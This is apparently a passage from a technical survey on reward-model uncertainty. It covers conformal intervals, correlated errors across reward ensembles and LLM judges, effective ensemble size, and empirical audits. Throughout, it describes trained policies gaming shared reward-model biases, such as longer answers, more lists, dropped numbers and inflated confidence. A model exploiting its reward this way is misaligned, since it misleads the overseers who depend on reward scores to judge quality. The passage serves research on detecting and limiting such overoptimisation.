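One radius could work throughout training if the estimated uncertainty of each response grew in step with the reward model's actual error. Hahami and colleagues treat such calibration as a precondition for their corrected reward. They point out that ordinary reward-model training undermines it, because developers who record only the winner give a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. They recommend graded labels and the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. For heavy-tailed uncertainty, they suggest averaging the lowest few per cent of the possible rewards instead of using the exponential formula. Their paper has no experiments. Good calibration on comparison data also would not ensure good calibration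 on a trained policy's outputs.

Conformal prediction builds intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate, whatever the distribution of the errors. Developers could have a trusted evaluator score 1,000 responses from the reference policy, then set the interval's half-width at roughly the 90th percentile of the reward model's absolute errors. For a new response from the same policy, the interval would contain the evaluator's score at least 90% of the time.

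A trained policy produces responses from a different distribution than the measured ones. The standard correction weights each measured error by how much more likely training has made that response, and weights the new response the same way. If the new response has more than 10% of the total weight, the interval becomes infinite. The 1,000 measured responses have an average weight of 1, so this happens when training has made the new response more than about 111 times as likely. In best-of-$n$ sampling, no response becomes more than $n$ times as likely, so the intervals stay finite for $n$ up to about 100. At a KL divergence of 32, a typical response is about $10^{14}$ times as likely as before, so the interval is infinite.

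Judgements of the trained policy's own outputs avoid this problem. Hahami and colleagues mention sending uncertain cases to a stronger language-model judge, though this again requires a better evaluator. People could also compare policies trained with different radii. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to reject a badly chosen radius. Developers would have to repeat the comparison as further training changed the policy.

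## What happens when reward errors are not independent

A radius that fits the typical error on one output can be far too small for a whole policy. The error in a policy's estimated value adds up the reward errors on everything the policy produces, and errors with a common cause do not cancel. Reward ensembles have a related weakness, because models trained in similar ways make similar mistakes, so their scores can agree on a response that they all overrate.

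### One bias across many outputs

Suppose a reward model scores each of the 100 steps an agent takes on a task, and its error on a step has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the total error has a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$. If instead all the error comes from an unknown bias for or against length, and the steps are about equally long, each step has about the same error. The total error then has a standard deviation of about $0.1\times100=10$, even though the standard deviation on a single step is still 0.1.

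In general, $n$ errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and average correlation $\rho$ have a total variance of

$$n\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation in the example from 1 to 3.3.

A coupled set that limits the total error to 2.58 contains the true reward 99% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 20% of the time if they are all the same. Mannor and colleagues' limit on the number of deviating states has the same weakness. With 100 states that each deviate 5% of the time, their set allows up to 13 deviations at once. If one cause makes all 100 states deviate together, the set excludes the truth 5% of the time instead of at most 1%. Shared errors are less of a problem for a rectangular set. Intervals wide enough to contain 100 independent errors 99% of the time also contain the shared bias, because on any one step it is no larger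 than a typical independent error.

A shared bias is also easier for training to exploit than an error on a single answer. If the reward model scores longer answers too highly, the policy can raise its score on every prompt by learning to write longer answers, whereas an error on one answer raises its score on only one prompt.

Developers may not know the direction of such a bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. An older model picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% of the time when it was concise. Four newer models had the opposite bias, picking the correct solution 75 to 85% of the time when it was concise and 56 to 71% of the time when it was verbose. After a correction for length, the older model was right less than half the time in both cases, so its high score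 on verbose solutions had come from the bias.

### The effective number of models

Now let $J$ reward models score the same response. Suppose each has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$. The error of their mean score has variance

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\Big[J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\,\sigma^2\Big]=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}.$$

With independent errors the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. The ensemble is therefore worth as much as

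$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish published it in 1965.

| Correlation | 4 models | 10 models | 100 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.08 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

However many models developers add, the effective number never exceeds $1/\rho$.

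Taking the minimum score does not get round this limit. Write each model's score as

$$r_j(y)=r^*(y)+b(y)+u_j(y),$$

where $b$ is the error that all the models share and $u_j$ is model $j$'s own error. The minimum is then $r^*(y)+b(y)+\min_j u_j(y)$, which still contains the whole of $b$. Suppose five models overrate a long, empty answer by 2, and their own errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the five scores is still 1.65 too high on average.

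The ambiguity set spanned by this ensemble contains the five rewards and their averages. All of them overrate the empty answer, so the true reward is outside the set, even though the models' close agreement makes the set look accurate. Subtracting a larger multiple of the variance does not help either if the models disagree just as much about ordinary answers, because it lowers every score by about the same amount and the empty answer still scores higher.

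### Shared errors in trained reward models

In 2022, Gleave and Irving reported negative results with reward ensembles and suggested that the members were too alike because they shared one pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much pretraining matters in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks (summarising online posts, helpful dialogue and factually accurate news summaries), they fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

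On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Their scores diverged under optimisation. In the post-summarising task, the largest models scored an average summary at 0.67, but one of them scored its top choice out of 64 summaries at 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed scored that choice at 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored it at 2.35. Rescoring with a model that shared the same pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much overstatement as rescoring with a differently pretrained one.

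Ensembles showed the same pattern. The table gives the share of best-of-64 summaries that a larger, 11-billion-parameter reward model scored higher than the initial policy's.

| Reward | Mean score (%) | Minimum score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| Single model | 85.3 | – |

With reinforcement learning, policies could overoptimise even against ensembles of differently pretrained reward models. Using the smallest reward models on the same task, Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01. The score given by the larger reward model fell from −0.40 to −1.78 for policies trained on a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 for those trained on the mean of five differently pretrained ones. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may have shared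 some of their errors. The researchers found more overoptimisation when they used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, as the judge.

The researchers also looked for changes in style that every member of an ensemble rewarded, and found five. In the dialogue task, lists appeared in about 8% of the answers in the preference data but roughly 50% of the answers from the model trained with the ensemble. Summaries of posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the original became about twice as long. When models were trained to summarise news accurately, their summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, leaving fewer details that could be wrong.

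Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, where the data contain mixed evidence. Training can push the policy far from that boundary, to outputs where all the models extrapolate in the same way. Their conclusions are less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, whose labels came from a gold reward model. Human comparisons contain annotators' habits and chance patterns that every reward model can learn.

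### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate what an ensemble's disagreement measures from what optimisation exploits. If the shared and individual errors are independent of one another, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\mathrm{Var}(b)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

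where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The shared error appears only in the first expression. A large disagreement can accompany an accurate mean, and a small one can accompany a very inaccurate mean.

Their Proposition 4 makes the point without any assumption of independence. Take any function $h(y)$ of the response, add it to the true reward and subtract it from the shared error:

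$$r^*(y)+b(y)=\big[r^*(y)+h(y)\big]+\big[b(y)-h(y)\big].$$

Suppose every reward model in an ensemble adds a bonus $h$ for longer answers. Either longer answers are better, or they are no better and all the models overrate them. The scores are identical in both cases, so we cannot determine which is true from the scores alone, however many models there are. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the form of the errors.

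A shared error does harm only where it varies between responses to the same prompt.

### How much a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage when a developer generates $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Let $z_k$ be the error of the mean score on response $k$. They assume that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, which means that $\mathbb E[e^{\lambda z_k}]\le e^{\lambda^2v/2}$ for every $\lambda$. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so for any $\lambda>0$

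$$\mathbb E\big[\max_k z_k\big]\le\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big]\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. Apart from any constant for the prompt, the chosen response's score exceeds its quality by at most this amount on average.

The expected loss compared with the best of the $K$ responses is at most twice as large. A response can be chosen over a better one only if the difference between their errors is at least the difference in quality, and that difference in errors is at most the largest error minus the smallest.

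For normal errors, $v=\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$. With $\sigma=1$ and 32 responses, the bound on overstatement is 2.63 for a single model. Four independent models lower it to 1.32 and a hundred lower it to 0.26. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models lower it only to 2.08 and a hundred to 1.87. Searching 1,024 responses instead of 32 raises all these bounds by 41%.

The slow growth in $K$ depends on the assumption about tails, which heavy-tailed errors violate. It also requires the errors to keep the same distribution, or at least the same bound, as the search proceeds. Under that condition, Afrin and Shihab allow the search to react to earlier scores, but they note that repeated policy training can break the condition by moving the policy to outputs where the reward models are less reliable. The bound is therefore better suited to best-of-$K$ than to PPO.

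### Measuring shared error against an imperfect standard

Developers can estimate each reward model's error by subtracting a stronger evaluator's score from the model's score, but the evaluator also makes mistakes. Each of its mistakes enters all the estimates and looks exactly like an error shared by the ensemble. If the evaluator's mistakes are independent of the ensemble's, they make the shared error look too large. If the evaluator has the same biases as the ensemble, the shared error looks too small because those biases cancel in the subtraction.

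Two evaluators can solve the first problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. Developers can estimate the ensemble's errors once with each evaluator and take the covariance between the two sets of estimates, which removes the evaluators' own noise. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single evaluator with noise of variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.63, while two evaluators gave 0.62.

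Independent evaluators are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, neither of which belonged to the ensemble. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must measure quality poorly on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a learned reward.

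### Audits of real ensembles

In one audit, Afrin and Shihab used reward models from three families to choose among responses from two small language models. An ensemble of four reward models was equivalent to 1.56 independent models with the first generator and 1.49 with the second. With 32 responses per prompt, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overestimate of the chosen response's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 with the first generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with the second. The quality gap between the chosen response and the best one shrank much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. They measured quality with a single held-out reward model, whose own errors may have lowered the estimates of how many independent models the ensemble was equivalent to.

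A second audit avoided that problem by checking GSM8K answers exactly. It scored 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems with five reward models, then chose among the solutions using each of six rules for combining the scores.

| Rule | Problems with a correct choice (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5 |
| Method that models shared causes of error | 9.2 |
| Mean | 10.0 |
| Minimum | 10.8 |
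| Mean less a penalty for disagreement | 10.8 |
| Weights that minimise the estimated error variance | 10.8 |

None of the rules was reliably better than the plain mean. The three rules that scored 10.8% each got one more problem right than the mean did. About 37% of the problems had a correct solution among the 32 attempts, so every rule missed most of the available gain. Using all five models instead of one improved the score by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Only 3% of the generator's attempts were correct, so the audit could easily have missed a modest difference between rules.

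Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify an ensemble's error from data, using a bound that does not assume normal tails. On 80 pairs of solutions, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. The certificate was valid but not useful, because in all 855 combinations of models, rule and search size it was no better than the limit set by the range of the scores. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

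### Shared errors among language models

Developers increasingly use language models to label comparisons or judge responses directly, so mistakes that these models share can enter the reward too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their makers and architectures differed.

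*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and were scored against the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and any number of similar models would be worth at most about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the expected rate under independence is about 0.02%.

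Some of these errors occur on sentences that people also disagree about. Restricting the test to items where at least 80% of people gave the same label raised the effective number only to 2.67, so ambiguity explains little of the dependence. On RewardBench, which asks for the better of two responses, the nine models had an effective number of 1.99. Asking them to reason step by step on the sentence task increased the correlation to 0.456. More elaborate voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another.

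*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models. The table gives the results on 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy (%) | Correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5 |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87 | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3 |
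| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 78 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5 |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They were still more accurate as a group than the eleven models with the highest effective number, because the effective number measures how much averaging reduces a typical member's error, not how large that error was before averaging.

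### Diversity from pretraining

The evidence favours varying the pretraining over varying only the last stage of training. Eisenstein and colleagues gained 2.7 percentage points by varying the pretraining in the test above. Hossain and colleagues found that adding a second copy of a judge, trained with a different seed, raised the effective number of judges in their ensemble by only 0.11. But pretraining is the most expensive stage, and a new random seed does not change the preference data or the annotators' habits.

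Mixing models from different families has mixed results. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all crossed family lines, and keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may bring little benefit. If two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that both accept the same one is

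$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering each model's error rate to 8% at the original correlation has about the same effect.

Gorbett and colleagues measured that fall in correlation when they paired models across families instead of within them. With a simple classifier reading each model's verdict from its internal activations, joint acceptance fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

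Choosing models by measured diversity may work better than choosing them by family. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse ensembles with others of similar ability and found that the diverse ones gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was on Humanity's Last Exam, where, per 100 questions, the diverse ensembles gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers but also gave 1.2 fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered.

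### Sets coupled along known biases

If developers suspect a particular bias, they can put it into the ambiguity set directly. Let $\phi(y)$ be the length of a response in hundreds of words, and let the set contain every reward

$$\hat r(y)-\theta\,\phi(y),\qquad |\theta|\le B .$$

The adversary chooses one value of $\theta$ for all prompts. Measured from the reference policy, the penalty is

$$B\,\big|\mathbb E_\pi[\phi]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\phi]\big| .$$

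With $B=0.3$, a policy whose average answer grows from 200 to 400 words has a penalty of 0.6. A policy that writes 100 words more on half of the prompts and 100 fewer on the other half has no penalty, because no single bias for or against length can inflate its score. Developers need not know the direction of the bias, because the penalty uses an absolute value. To guard against individual errors too, they can allow any sum of a length error and an error from a data-weighted ball. The two penalties then add, because the support function of a sum of sets is the sum of their support functions.

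A set like this protects only against the biases it includes, and penalising those can make others worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with GRPO and subtracted a fixed length penalty from the learned reward. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The penalty was fixed rather than a worst case over a set, but a robust penalty on length alone would not protect against a rise in confidence either.

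Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed collection of responses cannot show whether a correction removed a bias or replaced it with another, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the collection. The test has to include responses written by the trained policy and track several features at once. The researchers surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem.

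### Verifiable answers

A program can often check answers to mathematics and coding problems, and its errors have little in common with those of a reward model. Developers can therefore use these checks to measure the ensemble's shared error on such tasks, as Afrin and Shihab did with GSM8K. This works only if the policy can solve some of the problems. On one set of programming problems, their generator passed no tests, so the checks could not show which responses were better. Where checking works well, developers can also train on the checked results and do without the reward model. They would then need the reward model only for tasks that no program can check, where the shared error may be different.

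Logic can provide a weaker check without known answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models about claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. This does not contradict Afrin and Shihab's result, because the rule that exactly one claim is true comes from outside the models. On three datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their text answers were false, and the check could prove an error rate of 2% to 11%. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

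Developers could run a similar check on reward models by adding needless text to an answer and seeing whether every score rises. This would need no human labels, but they would have to be sure that the added text does not improve the answer.

### Fresh human labels

Human comparisons of the trained policy's responses with the reference policy's can test for shared errors without anyone having to identify the bias first. Suppose the learned reward scores the trained policy's responses 2.2 higher on every prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that the trained policy will win 90% of comparisons. If people prefer its responses only 60% of the time, its actual lead is about 0.4, so the learned reward overstates the lead by about 1.8. A few hundred comparisons are enough to detect a 30-percentage-point gap.

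Shared errors are easier to measure this way than individual ones because every comparison adds information about the same bias, whereas an error in a single response shows up only when people judge that response. Afrin and Shihab's certificate needs much more data than the win rate because it bounds the errors that any search of a given size could exploit, while the win rate measures one average for one policy.

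Disagreement between reward models is a poor guide to which responses people should label, because it is small where the models share an error. A random sample of the policy's responses includes such cases in proportion to how often they occur. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate shared errors and choose how to combine votes. When they used 100 human labels to choose a voting rule for each of eight factuality datasets, the procedure selected a plain majority vote every time.

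Human labels can also share errors. If annotators tend to favour confident answers, new comparisons will repeat that bias, and neither the win rate nor a larger sample will reveal it. In Kohli's data, ten human labels counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the count for the nine language models.
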